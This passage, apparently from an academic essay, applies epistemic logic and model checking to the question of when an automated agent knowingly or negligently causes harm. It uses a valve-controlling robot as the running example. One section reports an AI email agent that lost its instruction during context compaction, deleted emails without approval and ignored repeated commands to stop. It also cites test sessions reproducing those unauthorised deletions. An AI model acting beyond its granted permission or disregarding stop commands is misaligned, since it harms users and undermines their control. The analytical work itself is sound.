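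This reply creates a loophole in the known-safe rule. In run 5, the forgetful robot would satisfy the rule because it once received the reading "out", although that reading no longer influenced what it did. A company could even install a camera that sends its pictures to an archive nobody reads, and whenever the tunnel was empty, its robot would "know" that it was. It therefore seems better to let information the system received count against it, but to let only information it still had when it acted count as permission to act.

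The robot cannot use a deleted reading to choose its next action, so the reading is not part of its local state. Saying that the robot "knew" about the worker therefore means that it should have known, or that its designer should have given it a better memory. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* makes a similar distinction between what an agent actually believed, which is relevant to its intent, and what it should have believed, which may be more appropriate for liability.

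A designer can't be expected to keep everything, since, as Halpern and colleagues point out, perfect recall generally requires an unlimited number of local states. It is fairer to ask whether the designer could have kept the information that mattered with reasonable effort. For compaction, this often seems possible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the compaction methods they tested kept only 17% of users' standing instructions on average. A separate component that extracted these instructions and added them to the summary kept over 90%.

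Fault also depends on where the information was stored. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), agents keep track of their goals and progress through compaction because they can reread their files, but they lose rules that exist only in the context. On average, about a third of the rules were missing after the first compaction and two thirds after the tenth. An agent that could have reread a missing rule is like the robot that skipped its check, but if the only copy is gone, the agent is like the robot without a sensor, and the fault lies with whoever designed its memory.

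### Evidence of what the agent had to go on

In a real case, the choice of local states should depend on evidence. Besides a log of valve movements and injuries, investigators need records of the sensor's readings and of the information the controller still had when it acted. For a language-model agent, that information includes the summary it was working from. By comparing the two records, investigators can distinguish information that never arrived from information that the system received and lost.

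Such a record would help with an incident that Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, reported in early 2026. She had told an AI agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and not to act until she said so. Her large inbox triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction", she said, as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports that the agent tried to delete emails despite her repeated commands to stop. Losing the original instruction may explain why the agent started without approval, but it does not explain why the agent ignored her later commands.

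A sensor's specification helps determine which runs belong in the model. It should include the error rate in each direction and whether errors tend to repeat, since three readings from a stuck sensor provide no more evidence than one. If the valve sensor missed 30% of workers instead of 1%, the chance of a worker being inside after an "out" reading would be about 1 in 3,300, and it would be harder to call the robot's belief well founded where an injury could be fatal.

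Tests can show what the agent's behaviour responds to. Suppose investigators change only the reading, and the robot waits after "in" and opens the valve after "out". The reading must then be part of the robot's local state, even if the defence's model omits it, because the robot's choice depends only on that state. But if the robot opens the valve after either reading, it may have lost the reading or may be ignoring it.

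Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind, modelled on Yue's case, with an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Before compaction, the agent deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions. After compaction it did so in 30, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. They then repeated the sessions with the same summaries and mailboxes but restated the instruction in the next message. Unauthorised deletions fell to 13 sessions, so the agent's behaviour responded to the instruction. Forgetting does not excuse the deletions in those 13 sessions, because the agent had just received the instruction again.

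## Whether an agent knows everything its information implies

An agent can receive and keep information without working out what follows from it. The operator K_r cannot represent this failure because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent who knows φ in this sense also knows every consequence of φ. An agent that causes harm through carelessness can therefore count as having caused it knowingly.

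### Where omniscience comes from

Three closure laws follow from defining knowledge as truth at every point the agent cannot distinguish from the present one. Necessitation and law K, which is also called *closure under known implication*, are already familiar. The third is *closure under logical equivalence*, which means that if φ and ψ are always true at the same points, an agent who knows one knows the other.

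In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) call an agent *fully logically omniscient* if it knows everything that follows from the formulas it knows, taken together. Every agent in an interpreted system has this property, because if those formulas all hold at every point the agent cannot rule out, anything they imply also holds at those points.

If knowledge is defined as truth at all the points compatible with an agent's information, then the agent knows everything that information implies, whether it is a bedside lamp or a mathematician. Anyone who wants to avoid this omniscience therefore has to change the definition, for instance by admitting points where logic fails or by requiring more than truth at all the points.

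### A log that the robot never put together

In a variant constructed for illustration, the valve robot has no sensor, so its model contains only runs 3, 4, 7 and 8. But a badge reader at the tunnel door records every passage, and the robot's memory holds the log from time 0. Only one worker uses the tunnel. In runs 3 and 4, the memory contains three items:

- The worker's badge entered: e.
- The log shows no exit: ¬x.
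- If the badge entered and the log shows no exit, the worker is inside: (e ∧ ¬x) → in.

In runs 7 and 8, the log shows an exit as well. The reader is never wrong, so the rule is true in all four runs. In run 3, the robot never combines the three items. It opens the valve and injures the worker.

By closure, K_r in and K_r AX(opened → harm) are both true at time 1. Run 3 therefore violates the knowing-harm rule, as did run 1, in which the robot saw the worker and opened the valve anyway. The missed-opportunity formula, which represents mere carelessness, is false because it requires that the robot did not know where the worker was. Deleting the rule stored in the robot's memory would not change this, since every agent knows whatever is true in all runs.

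In run 7, assuming omniscience favours the robot. The log records an exit, so K_r ¬in is true and opening the valve satisfies the known-safe rule. But the robot never consulted the log and would have opened the valve whatever it recorded.

Now suppose that the log reaches the robot only in encrypted form. *Algorithmic Knowledge*, by Halpern, Moses and Vardi, discusses public-key cryptography, where reading a message requires a secret such as the factors of a very large number. The robot doesn't have the factors and cannot compute them. But the encrypted text fully determines the message, so the worker is inside at every point where the robot holds this text, and K_r in is again true. Halpern, Moses and Vardi accept this result and remark that such knowledge would probably be of no practical use to the agent. The result is plainly wrong for a charge of knowingly causing harm.

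### Adding a condition of awareness

*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) proposed a logic in which an agent must be aware of a concept to have beliefs about it. *Awareness* (Schipper, 2014) sets out the version for knowledge. At each point, agent i has an awareness set, which contains the formulas it is aware of. The agent *implicitly* knows φ if K_i φ is true. It *explicitly* knows φ, written X_i φ here, if K_i φ is true and φ is in its awareness set.

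The modeller may put any formulas in the set. If the robot's set contains e, ¬x and the rule but not "in", the robot explicitly knows those three items but not the conclusion. The modeller handles the encrypted log the same way, by leaving "in" out of the set.

All three closure laws fail, because the set may lack a law of logic, a consequence of what the agent knows, or an equivalent statement of something the agent knows. Law T still holds, because explicit knowledge still requires K_i φ. Halpern and Pucella prove in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that, for a single agent, T is then the only law of knowledge that holds, so an agent can know φ without knowing that they know it.

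The modeller can choose the awareness set freely, so someone has to explain where it comes from. In the example, the robot fails to know that the worker is inside because the modeller left that formula out of the set. Halpern and Pucella think awareness sets are useful when the method of computation is unknown or irrelevant. For example, Alice may want to reason about whether Eve has decrypted a message without knowing what algorithm Eve uses. An accident investigator whose records show that the robot never stored "in" is in much the same position.

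Economists mostly use a stricter version, in which an agent is aware of a formula exactly when it is aware of every basic fact the formula mentions. This version models agents that lack a concept, so it doesn't help with the badge log, where the robot has the concepts but hasn't made an inference. The rule mentions "in", so a robot that is aware of the rule is aware of "in", and since K_r in is true, X_r in is true as well. Closure under known implication always holds in this version, because any agent that is aware of φ → ψ is aware of ψ.

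### Knowledge as the answer of an algorithm

Halpern, Moses and Vardi split the agent's local state into an algorithm A and data d. Given a formula φ and the data, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has *algorithmic knowledge* of φ if A(φ, d) = "Yes". A "No" means that the agent does not know φ, so φ may still be true.

An algorithm is *sound* if it answers "Yes" only where K_i φ is true and "No" only where K_i φ is false. It is *complete* if it never answers "?". If the algorithm is sound, the agent implicitly knows everything it knows algorithmically. If the algorithm is also complete, the agent algorithmically knows everything it knows implicitly. An unsound algorithm yields beliefs, which may be false.

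The algorithm has to be part of the agent's local state. Otherwise every agent would have a perfect method for any single yes-or-no question, since either "always answer Yes" or "always answer No" is correct. Being able to run both doesn't help an agent unless it knows which one to trust, just as knowing that one of two passwords works doesn't help the person in front of the safe.

If the robot's algorithm only looks up formulas in memory, it returns "?" for "in". An algorithm that also applies stored rules returns "Yes". Both are sound, and both fail on the encrypted log unless the robot gets the key. Separating the algorithm from the data also lets us describe how two agents differ. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, a novice and an expert play blackjack. The expert has better data (remembered cards from earlier rounds) and a better algorithm for deciding whether to draw.

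No closure law holds for every algorithm, and law T holds only for sound ones. However, the modeller must know the agent's algorithm, which is easier when the agent is a valve controller than when it is a person. Knowledge also becomes relative to that algorithm. Halpern and Pucella point out that "Alice knows that n is prime" would have to mean that she knows it by one particular test.

Algorithmic knowledge also poses a problem for judging blame, because it requires only that the algorithm *would* answer "Yes" if run. A robot that could have worked out in a millisecond that the worker was inside, but never ran the algorithm before opening the valve, has algorithmic knowledge of the danger. It would therefore be guilty of knowingly causing harm, the verdict that the remedy was supposed to avoid. An agent's information may imply a conclusion, the agent may be able to compute it, or the agent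 may have actually computed it, and only the last resembles "knew" in the ordinary sense.

### Points where logic fails

Another remedy keeps the original definition of knowledge but lets agents consider *impossible worlds*. The modeller lists which formulas are true at such a world, and the list need not obey logic. For run 3, the modeller can add a world to the points that the robot cannot rule out. In this world, the badge entered, the log contains no exit, the rule is true and the worker is outside. The robot still knows the first three items, because they are true at every point it cannot rule out, but it no longer knows that the worker is inside.

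Because the lists are arbitrary, the three closure laws fail here too. If the points the agent considers always include the actual one, law T is again the only law that holds.

Impossible worlds are naturally suited to modeling an agent who has pictured the situation wrongly. In Halpern and Pucella's example, Alice does not know whether a large number n is prime. She seems to consider two possibilities, but one is contradictory, because n is prime either in every possible world or in none. With impossible worlds, she can consider both. An awareness set would represent only that she has not computed the answer.

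Awareness sets and impossible worlds give different results when the model includes risk. Suppose the tunnel is occupied one time in ten, and a robot that overlooked its log still estimates the risk at 10%. In a model with awareness sets, probabilities apply only to genuine points. The worker is inside at every genuine point with this log, so the probability of "in" is 1, and the model represents the robot as practically certain of the injury. With impossible worlds, the modeller can give a weight of 0.9 to worlds where the log is the same and the worker is outside. The robot's estimate is then 0.1, which is the right figure for a charge of recklessness because that charge depends on the risk the robot was aware of. The drawback is that the usual laws of probability fail as well, so an agent's probabilities for φ and ¬φ may add up to more or less than 1.

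It is often unclear which impossible worlds to add. Halpern and Pucella suggest starting from a rough description of the situation and keeping every world that passes a simple test. The test might show that 3 is prime, but not whether 2^24036583 − 1 is. In the robot example, the rough description could allow any combination of log entries and positions. A test that doesn't compare the log with the worker's position keeps the world where the log records no exit but the worker is outside. A slightly more thorough test removes that world, but if the log is encrypted, no test the robot can feasibly run does so.

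### Reasoning that takes time

The remaining approach gives reasoning a place in the run itself. In the *step-logics* of Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, which Halpern and colleagues treat as a special case of algorithmic knowledge, an agent explicitly knows only the formulas it has deduced so far. If it can make one inference per step, the robot's reasoning in run 3 could go like this:

| Time | New item in memory |
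|---|---|
| 0 | e, ¬x and the rule |
| 1 | e ∧ ¬x |
| 2 | in |
| 3 | opening the valve would injure the worker |

The robot chooses to open the valve at time 1, two steps before it concludes that doing so is dangerous. It therefore does not knowingly cause harm, although it would have known of the danger if it had waited.

Closure under known implication takes time here. An agent that has φ and φ → ψ will have ψ later, if its rules allow the inference and the agent makes it. An agent with incomplete rules will never draw some of the conclusions that its information implies. Fagin and colleagues mention a student who knows that x + a = b but never concludes that x = b − a, because he doesn't know that one may subtract the same quantity from both sides.

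The modeller has to decide how many inferences fit into a step. Halpern and colleagues warn that time in a run differs from time in a computation, and that one round may contain a great many machine instructions. If the robot can make a thousand inferences per round, it could have had the answer well before time 1, and the table above would do little to excuse it.

The approaches treat the readable log as follows.

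| Approach | Does the robot know "in" at time 1? | Closed under known implication? | What the modeller must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard K | yes | yes | nothing further |
| Awareness of basic facts | yes | yes | the robot's vocabulary |
| Arbitrary awareness sets | not if the set omits it | no | a set of formulas |
| Algorithmic knowledge | only if the algorithm applies rules | no | the algorithm |
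| Impossible worlds | not if such a world is included | no | the worlds, or a test for them |
| Step-logic, one inference per step | no | only with delay | inference rules and a speed |

Some newer work keeps closure. In Tao and Zhang's logic of foreseeing hazards, a car that knows φ → ψ and has the ability to foresee φ also has the ability to foresee ψ. By the same axiom, a robot that can foresee opening the valve while the log shows an entry and no exit can foresee opening it onto a worker, provided it knows that such a log means someone is inside. The axiom suits a well-built car, but it rules out a robot that fails to make the connection.

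### What omniscient knowledge is good for

*What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) describes K_i as an external, information-based notion, and its defenders never intended it to describe reasoning. The robot's failure to notice what its information implies is therefore not an objection to K_i.

By the earlier theorem about safe designs, a robot that never causes harm opens the valve only when it knows that the tunnel is empty. The knowledge in this theorem is also K_r. A controller whose only instruction is "open only if the last line of the log is an exit" has no formula for "in" and makes no inferences, yet it never injures anyone, and K_r ¬in is true whenever it opens the valve. Requiring it to also hold an explicit belief about the tunnel would not make it safer.

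However, an agent cannot act on information it has not processed. Halpern and colleagues note that designers who write "once A knows that B has received the message, A stops sending" often have a particular test in mind, such as whether an acknowledgement has arrived. A may already be able to infer from a third party's message that B received it, but nobody expects A to check. For the valve, this suggests that a robot should get credit for knowing that the tunnel is empty only if its action depended on a test of that fact. The one-line controller meets this condition, but the robot in run 7 that ignored its log does not, even though K_r ¬in is true for both.

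Much of the dispute about omniscience then depends on which legal phrase one wants to formalize. "Knew" requires explicit knowledge, while "should have known" concerns what the agent could have inferred from its information. K_r is at least a candidate for formalizing the second phrase.

### Negligence as a failure to infer

This suggests a simple definition, constructed for illustration: an agent negligently causes harm if it implicitly knew that its act would cause the harm but did not explicitly know it. If φ stands for AX(opened → harm), the condition is K_r φ ∧ ¬X_r φ. X_r φ must mean that the robot has worked φ out, as in step-logic. If it meant that the robot's algorithm would output "Yes" when queried about φ, a robot that never ran the query would again count as knowing φ.

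The definition gives the right result for the readable log. A robot that had all the information it needed but did not draw the conclusion was negligent, while one that drew the conclusion and still opened the valve acted knowingly. In the original run 3, however, the robot skipped its sensor and had no log. Its information did not determine where the worker was, so K_r φ is false and the robot wrongly counts as not negligent, even though failing to look is the most familiar kind of carelessness. With the encrypted log, K_r φ is true and X_r φ is false, so the robot wrongly counts as negligent for not having factored the number.

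Both faults have the same source. K_r combines the agent's actual data with unlimited reasoning, whereas a standard of care should set a reasonable level for each. The split between data and algorithm makes this possible. Let d_n be the data that a reasonable agent would have had, including any reading it would have taken, and let A_n be a sound algorithm that such an agent would have run. In a second definition constructed for illustration, the robot should have known φ if

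A_n(φ, d_n) = "Yes" in time for the robot's choice, and the robot had not worked φ out.

This extends the earlier reference observer, which saw more than the robot but still knew everything its information implied. The table applies both definitions to five cases in which the valve opens onto the worker. The bottom two cases have no log, and the other three have no sensor.

| Case | K_r φ | X_r φ | Implicit without explicit | Reasonable data and algorithm |
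|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drew the conclusion from the log | yes | yes | acted knowingly | acted knowingly |
| Had a readable log, drew no conclusion | yes | no | negligent | negligent |
| Had an encrypted log and no key | yes | no | negligent | not negligent |
| Skipped a working sensor | no | no | not negligent | negligent |
| Had no way to find out | no | no | not negligent | not negligent |

The second definition classifies all five cases correctly, but only because the modeller chose d_n and A_n sensibly. If a reasonable operator would have obtained the key to the log, the key belongs in d_n and the third case becomes negligence.

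### Harms that the agent has no concept of

An agent may also never have thought of the harm. Schipper distinguishes this *unawareness* from ordinary ignorance, where someone lacks information about a possibility they can conceive of. In his example, the owner of a firm wonders whether a lawsuit will reduce its value. A potential buyer has no view on the lawsuit because she has never thought of it.

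A common definition counts an agent as aware of φ if it either knows φ or knows that it does not know φ. Under standard knowledge, this makes every agent aware of everything, because by law 5 an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not. Explicit knowledge avoids the problem. If a robot's vocabulary has no term for injury, it does not explicitly know that opening the valve will injure the worker. Nor does it explicitly know that it lacks this knowledge, because that statement also contains the missing term. The robot is therefore unaware that it will cause the injury, so explicit knowledge can represent the inadvertent wrongdoer that K_r could not.

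Representing such an agent is easier than deciding whether to blame it. Suppose the pipe carries a new gas that everyone believes to be harmless. The robot sees the worker and opens the valve, and the gas injures him. If the gas is harmful in every run of the model, K_r φ is true, and the robot is negligent under the definition of negligence as implicit without explicit knowledge, even though nobody had yet discovered the harm. Under the second definition, the reasonable agent needs a vocabulary as well as data and an algorithm. If nobody at the time could have conceived of the injury, the question of whether it would occur cannot be put to A_n.

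The essay *Or Should Have Known* argues that economic accounts of negligence fail here. It mainly criticises Richard Posner, an American judge who analysed the law in terms of costs and benefits. Posner discusses a trespasser who slept in an unfinished house and suffocated because the builder had connected a gas main to the water pipes. According to Posner, the trespasser could not weigh unforeseeable costs and had no reason to foresee suffocation. The essay replies that these two statements do not fit together. If a danger is missing from a person's list of possible outcomes, the person assigns it no expected cost and so can have no reason to look for it. If the danger is on the list with a low probability, the person has already foreseen it.

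By the same argument, the Hand formula can be applied only to harms that someone has thought of. Making information easier to get would not help, since people who do not know that something is missing do not know what to search for. The essay therefore favors rules based on causation over rules that depend on fine judgments about what someone knew.

It goes too far in treating every reason to investigate as a calculation about a particular harm. A rule that operators must test any new gas before piping it past people applies even if no one has imagined the injury that the test reveals. An operator who skipped the test is open to blame for doing so, but one who tested the gas by the best methods of the day is not.

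Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2024), in *Tort Liability and Unawareness*, take a more favourable view of negligence. They consider people who are at first unaware that an act can cause harm and later become aware of it. Their definition of unawareness includes failing to conceive of an act or a consequence, as with a new technology or disease, and failing to see that a known product can cause a known injury. They argue that negligence has an important advantage over strict liability because courts that apply it have to state a standard of due care, which spreads awareness of how likely the harm is. If a court ruled that controllers must check the badge log before opening a valve, other operators would learn of the danger and the remedy. Under strict liability, the court could order compensation without mentioning the log. This is a good reason to prefer negligence for the second accident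 of a kind, but it gives no reason to blame whoever caused the first.

### How much inference to demand

No agent can draw every conclusion from its data, so a standard has to specify which conclusions matter. Halpern and colleagues define a weaker form of completeness for this purpose. An algorithm is complete for a given set of formulas and a given set of data if it answers "Yes" or "No" to each of those formulas on each of those data. For the valve, the set of formulas could contain only the question of whether the worker is inside, and the data could be any the robot might have when it is able to open the valve. A designer can build a controller that checks its log for the answer before every opening and keeps the valve shut if the result is "?". This check would have prevented the injury without requiring the robot to know everything its data implied.

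Whether a particular inference was too hard is partly an empirical matter, and the general difficulty of logic is not evidence either way. Testing whether a formula of multi-agent S5 is valid can take enormous resources, but Halpern and colleagues stress that this does not make it hard to compute what an agent knows in a given situation. *Epistemic Skills* (2025) gives a polynomial-time method for checking quantifier-free formulas about knowledge in a finite model that is written out in full. However, a model with a point for every possible log or key may be far too large to write out.

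Investigators can instead run comparable controllers on the data the robot held, with the same hardware and the same time to decide. They should supply the whole log, since an inference from three lines looks easy once someone has picked those lines out of forty thousand. The result may depend on the log's layout. If the controllers find the missing exit when the log lists open entries separately, but not when it mixes them with years of old records, the fault may lie with whoever designed the log.

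How much computing the answer was worth depends on the expected loss from opening the valve without it. With the earlier figures, that loss is 10, so an inference that settles the matter is worth making if the computing it takes is a smaller loss than that. This comparison has to use the one-in-ten probability from before the robot analysed the log, because an omniscient agent would already assign a probability of 0 or 1 and have nothing left to compute.

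## Whether a model or a recorded run can settle the verdict

Applying any of the rules so far, except the outcome rule, requires working out what the robot knew or could have known. The trace of a single run, however detailed, is not enough for this. In the system of all eight runs, run 3's trace, "skip, open, harm", complies with the knowing-harm rule. Without runs 5 to 8, the robot counts as knowing of the harm, and the same trace violates the rule. A procedure that receives only the trace therefore cannot give the correct verdict in both cases.

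### Properties of traces and of sets of traces

A requirement, such as "Nobody gets hurt", is a *trace property* if a system meets it exactly when each of its traces meets it on its own. Deleting some of a system's runs cannot make it violate a trace property, since the remaining traces are unchanged. Deleting runs can, however, make a system violate the knowing-harm rule. The robot without a sensor complies with the rule in all of its runs, 3, 4, 7 and 8, but deleting runs 7 and 8 makes run 3 a violation. The rule is therefore a *hyperproperty*, a property of a whole set of traces that cannot be decided by looking at each trace alone.

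Under the known-safe rule, as shown earlier, a design complies exactly when opening the valve never causes harm, so one can check a design trace by trace. But whether run 7 complies depends on whether run 3 is possible.

Some logics compare traces directly. HyperLTL, for example, can quantify over traces, and the knowing-harm rule for the eight runs then becomes:

- For every trace π in which the valve opens, there is a trace π′ that looks the same to the robot until the valve opens, and in which the valve also opens but harms nobody.

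For run 3, π′ is run 7. Run 1 has no such trace, so it is a violation. The formula works because the valve opens only once. If the valve could open many times, the harmless alternative might be a different trace each time, but the formula allows only one π′ for the whole of π.

*A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) points out that logics of knowledge define hyperproperties, because their semantics relates several possible courses of events. But Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat proved in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logic* (2014) that logics of knowledge and logics for hyperproperties can each express things the other cannot. Logics of knowledge cannot impose a requirement on several paths at once as they unfold. HyperCTL\*, a branching-time relative of HyperLTL, cannot relate an unbounded number of paths at one moment, which K_i does whenever an agent has unboundedly many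 histories to rule out. The 2013 paper states that its own logic, HyperCTL, can express knowledge for agents that share a clock, which is hard to reconcile with the later proof. Adding past operators to HyperCTL\* produces a logic that can express everything both kinds of logic can.

### Labelling the states of the valve model

*Model checking* is the automatic evaluation of a formula in a model. The procedure that Lomuscio and Penczek describe for CTLK starts with the innermost part of the formula and works outwards, finding at each stage the set of states where that part is true. For ¬φ it takes all the states outside the set for φ, and for φ ∧ ψ it takes the states that both sets share. The two operators that matter most here work in similar ways:

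- For AX φ, find the states where φ is false, mark every state with a transition into one of them, and keep the unmarked states.
- For K_r φ, find the states where φ is false, mark every reachable state in which the robot has the same local state as in one of them, and keep the unmarked states.

The valve model has 22 global states. For K_r AX(opened → harm), the procedure goes as follows:

| Formula | True in | False in |
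|---|---|---|
| opened → harm | 20 states | the states at time 2 of runs 5 and 7, where the valve has opened into an empty tunnel |
| AX(opened → harm) | 20 states | the states just before those, with the worker out and the robot in "seen out" or "not looked" |
| K_r AX(opened → harm) | 19 states | the same two states, and the state with the worker in and the robot in "not looked" |

The last row contains the only step that involves knowledge. The state with the worker inside and the robot in "not looked" loses its label because the robot's local state is the same there as in a state where the tunnel is empty.

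The robot can open the valve from four states, all at time 1. Of these, only the state in which it has seen the worker satisfies K_r AX(opened → harm), meaning the robot knows that harm will follow if it opens the valve. AX ¬opened is false in that state, so the knowing-harm rule, AG(K_r AX(opened → harm) → AX ¬opened), is false there and at the start of every run with the worker inside. A model checker reports that the design breaks the rule and can produce run 1 as a counterexample.

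Starting from "opened → ¬harm" instead removes the label from three of the four states. The robot opens the valve from those three states in runs 1, 3 and 7, which are the runs that violate the known-safe rule.

### Recording what the agent knew when it acted

A verdict usually comes after the harm, but CTLK has no operators for the past. A formula evaluated at time 2 in run 1, when the worker is injured, therefore cannot refer to what the robot knew at time 1.

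A *history variable* solves this by recording in the current state what was true earlier, as "opened" records the robot's last move. The modeller first labels the states where K_r AX(opened → harm) is true, then adds a new basic fact, "knew", to every state that directly follows one of them. The formula "opened ∧ knew" is true only at time 2 in run 1. Kong and Lomuscio's algorithm for CTL\*K, an extension of CTLK that allows more complex statements about paths, uses a similar substitution. It finds where a knowledge formula inside such a statement is true and replaces the formula with a new basic fact.

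The history variable, which records what the robot knew earlier, belongs in the environment. If it were in the robot's own local state, the forgetful robot would regain the reading it loses before it acts. The modeller also has to split a state in two if two histories lead to it and the robot had the knowledge in only one of them.

Lomuscio and Penczek describe an alternative, an extension of CTLK with the operator AY. AY φ is true if φ holds in every state that leads directly to the present one. The formula

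opened ∧ AY K_r AX(opened → harm)

is again true only at time 2 in run 1. But AY takes in all the states that could have come before, including ones the actual run did not pass through. Suppose the state after the injury recorded only that the valve was open and the worker was hurt. Runs 1 and 3 would then share this state, and since the robot did not know of the harm in run 3, the formula would also be false in run 1.

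A logic that evaluates formulas along a single trace does not have this problem. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, use one with the operators "before", for the previous moment, and "once", for the present or any earlier moment. The verdict can then be written as

once(opened ∧ before K_r next(opened → harm)).

Here K_r covers every trace on which the robot has made the same observations so far, so "next" can replace AX. The formula is true from time 2 onwards in run 1 and never true in the other runs. With "once", a judge no longer has to count the steps back to the act, which the logic of Gladyshev and colleagues required.

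### How hard the checking is

If the model lists every state and an agent's knowledge depends only on its current local state, checking a CTLK formula takes polynomial time, so adding knowledge operators to CTL does not raise the complexity class of model checking. But engineers rarely list every state. They describe each component separately, and 20 two-state components have about a million combinations.

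Lomuscio and Raimondi prove in *The complexity of model checking concurrent programs against CTLK specifications* that the problem is PSPACE-complete for such compact descriptions. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and again no harder than for CTL alone. Their algorithm stores only the few states it is currently working on, without ever building the whole model. To test K_r φ, it looks for a reachable state in which the robot's component is the same as in the current state and φ is false.

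Model checking takes more computation under perfect recall. The algorithm must track which global states are compatible with everything the agent has observed, and a model with n states has up to 2^n sets of states. If a formula concerns one agent's knowledge of another's knowledge, the algorithm needs a further layer of such sets. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano, 2024) measures this nesting by a formula's *alternation depth*, the largest number of switches between agents in its nested knowledge operators, counting the first operator as one. The formula K_r ¬K_r in has depth 1, and K_m K_r in, where m is another agent, has depth 2. The paper proves that the problem at depth k is complete for (k − 1)-EXPSPACE, settling a question that had been open for 20 years. The memory required can therefore grow as a tower of k − 1 exponentials.

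| How the system is given | What agents remember | Formulas | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| every state listed | current local state | CTLK | polynomial time |
| every state listed | current local state | CTL\*K | PSPACE-complete |
| separate components | current local state | CTLK | PSPACE-complete |
| every state listed | everything observed | CTLK, depth k | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete |
| every state listed | everything observed | CTLK with common knowledge | undecidable |

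The formulas for the valve robot's own knowledge all have depth 1, and at that depth polynomial memory is enough even with perfect recall. Depth 2 arises when one agent's duty depends on another's ignorance, as when Ann had to tell Uma about her father because Uma did not know.

In 1999, van der Meyden and Shilov proved that no algorithm can check every formula that combines "until" with common knowledge if agents have perfect recall. Without "until", the problem is PSPACE-complete. Lomuscio and Penczek knew of no earlier work on model checking of this kind. The undecidability result does not affect rules about a single agent, but it would affect a rule that blamed a group only if the danger was common knowledge among its members.

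Some restrictions reduce the computation required. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano show that polynomial memory is enough, even with common knowledge, for agents that share a clock and never learn anything new from their observations. This result doesn't cover a robot that checks a sensor to learn something. For formulas about knowledge and the past, Cohen and Lomuscio show in *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall* that the complexity is polynomial in the size of the system for specifications they call positive and exponential for those they call negative, however deeply the knowledge operators are nested.

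Judging recklessness also requires probabilities, which can make model checking undecidable again. Van der Meyden and Patra (2015), in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, consider randomly changing systems that agents observe only in part. With perfect recall and a shared clock, model checking is decidable for some restricted logics if their temporal operators cover a fixed number of future steps, but undecidable if the operators can cover an unlimited number. The risk that the robot took with its second move concerns only one step, whereas a rule that its estimate of the risk must never exceed a limit in an endless run requires the unbounded operators.

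### What the tools can handle

The number of states is often a greater obstacle than the complexity class. MCMAS, an open-source model checker for CTLK, encodes each state as a row of bits (five are enough for the 22 states of the valve model). It represents a set of states as a yes-or-no function of those bits, which it stores as a compact graph called a *binary decision diagram*. In 2015, Lomuscio and Penczek put the practical limit at around 10^12 reachable states, depending on the example.

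*Bounded model checking*, which the tool VerICS uses, translates "there is a run of at most k steps in which this happens" into a formula of propositional logic and passes it to a program that looks for truth values that make it true. In 2015 it could handle between 10^6 and 10^50 states, with k between about 10 and 40. The method can confirm that some path exists or that an agent considers something possible, but a failed search doesn't rule these out unless k is large enough to cover the whole model.

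This limitation favours the defence under the knowing-harm rule. To show that the robot did *not* know of the harm, the defence needs only one state in which the robot has the same local state and can open the valve harmlessly, and bounded model checking is good at finding such a state. Showing that the robot did know requires examining every state with that local state. Under the known-safe rule, the limitation favours the prosecution, because one state with that local state from which opening the valve causes harm is enough to convict.

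Another technique, *partial order reduction*, leaves out runs that differ from others only in the order of independent actions. In tests on the trains that share a tunnel, it reduced the model to 3 + 4(n − 1) states for n trains, or 39 for ten trains, whereas the full model grows exponentially. But the method only preserves formulas without a next-step operator, and the rules for the valve use one, AX. A modeller would have to reformulate those rules before using the method.

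Model checkers also limit what agents can remember. MCMAS bases an agent's knowledge on its current local state. MCK also supports perfect recall, but only for one agent when Kong and Lomuscio compared the tools in 2017. Perfect recall for one agent is enough to check what the robot knows, but not what an inspector with perfect recall knows about the robot's knowledge.

### Logics for runs that have ended

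The valve model needed an idle loop because CTLK is normally evaluated on infinite paths. *Model Checking Multi-Agent Systems against LDLK Specifications on Finite Traces* (Kong and Lomuscio, 2018) develops a logic of knowledge for runs that end. Some formulas have a different meaning on these runs. For example, "at every moment, train 1 is in the tunnel now or later" means that the train is in the tunnel infinitely often if the run is infinite, but that it is in the tunnel at the end if the run is finite.

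In a finite-trace logic, the temporal operators stop at the end of the trace, but the knowledge operator K_i still covers every reachable state of the model, since the agents may not know when the run will end. Such a logic therefore makes a finished run easier to describe, but the trace alone still does not determine what an agent knew.

Checking formulas in this logic is PSPACE-complete when the model lists every state. The method adds an agent that is "alive" until the run ends and "dead" afterwards, so that a tool built for infinite runs can check finite ones. In tests on a network protocol, the researchers checked that if the protocol stopped the moment the receiver learned a certain bit, the sender would know that the receiver had a certain earlier bit. At first the tool failed to finish within three hours, even on smaller models. It succeeded after the researchers moved part of the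 formula into the model by letting the added agent mark the last state. The largest case had about 10^13 reachable states and took 3,617 seconds to prepare and 773 seconds to check.

### Judging a recorded run

Much of this work can be done before anything goes wrong. K_r φ has the same value wherever the robot has the same local state, so the result of labelling the model can be stored as a short list. For the eight runs, the list of local states in which opening the valve would knowingly cause harm has one entry, "seen in". A program monitoring the system as it runs could look up the robot's local state in this list each time the valve opened. It would not have to do any model checking, but it would need access to the robot's local state, and the list would be only as accurate as the model.

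A monitor without that access is itself an agent with limited information. Suppose monitor m observes only valve movements and injuries. The table, constructed for illustration, shows what m can conclude.

| Log | Runs that fit | Outcome rule | Knowing-harm rule | Known-safe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opened, injury | 1, 3 | violation | undecided | violation |
| opened, no injury | 5, 7 | no violation | no violation | undecided |
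| not opened | 2, 4, 6, 8 | no violation | no violation | no violation |

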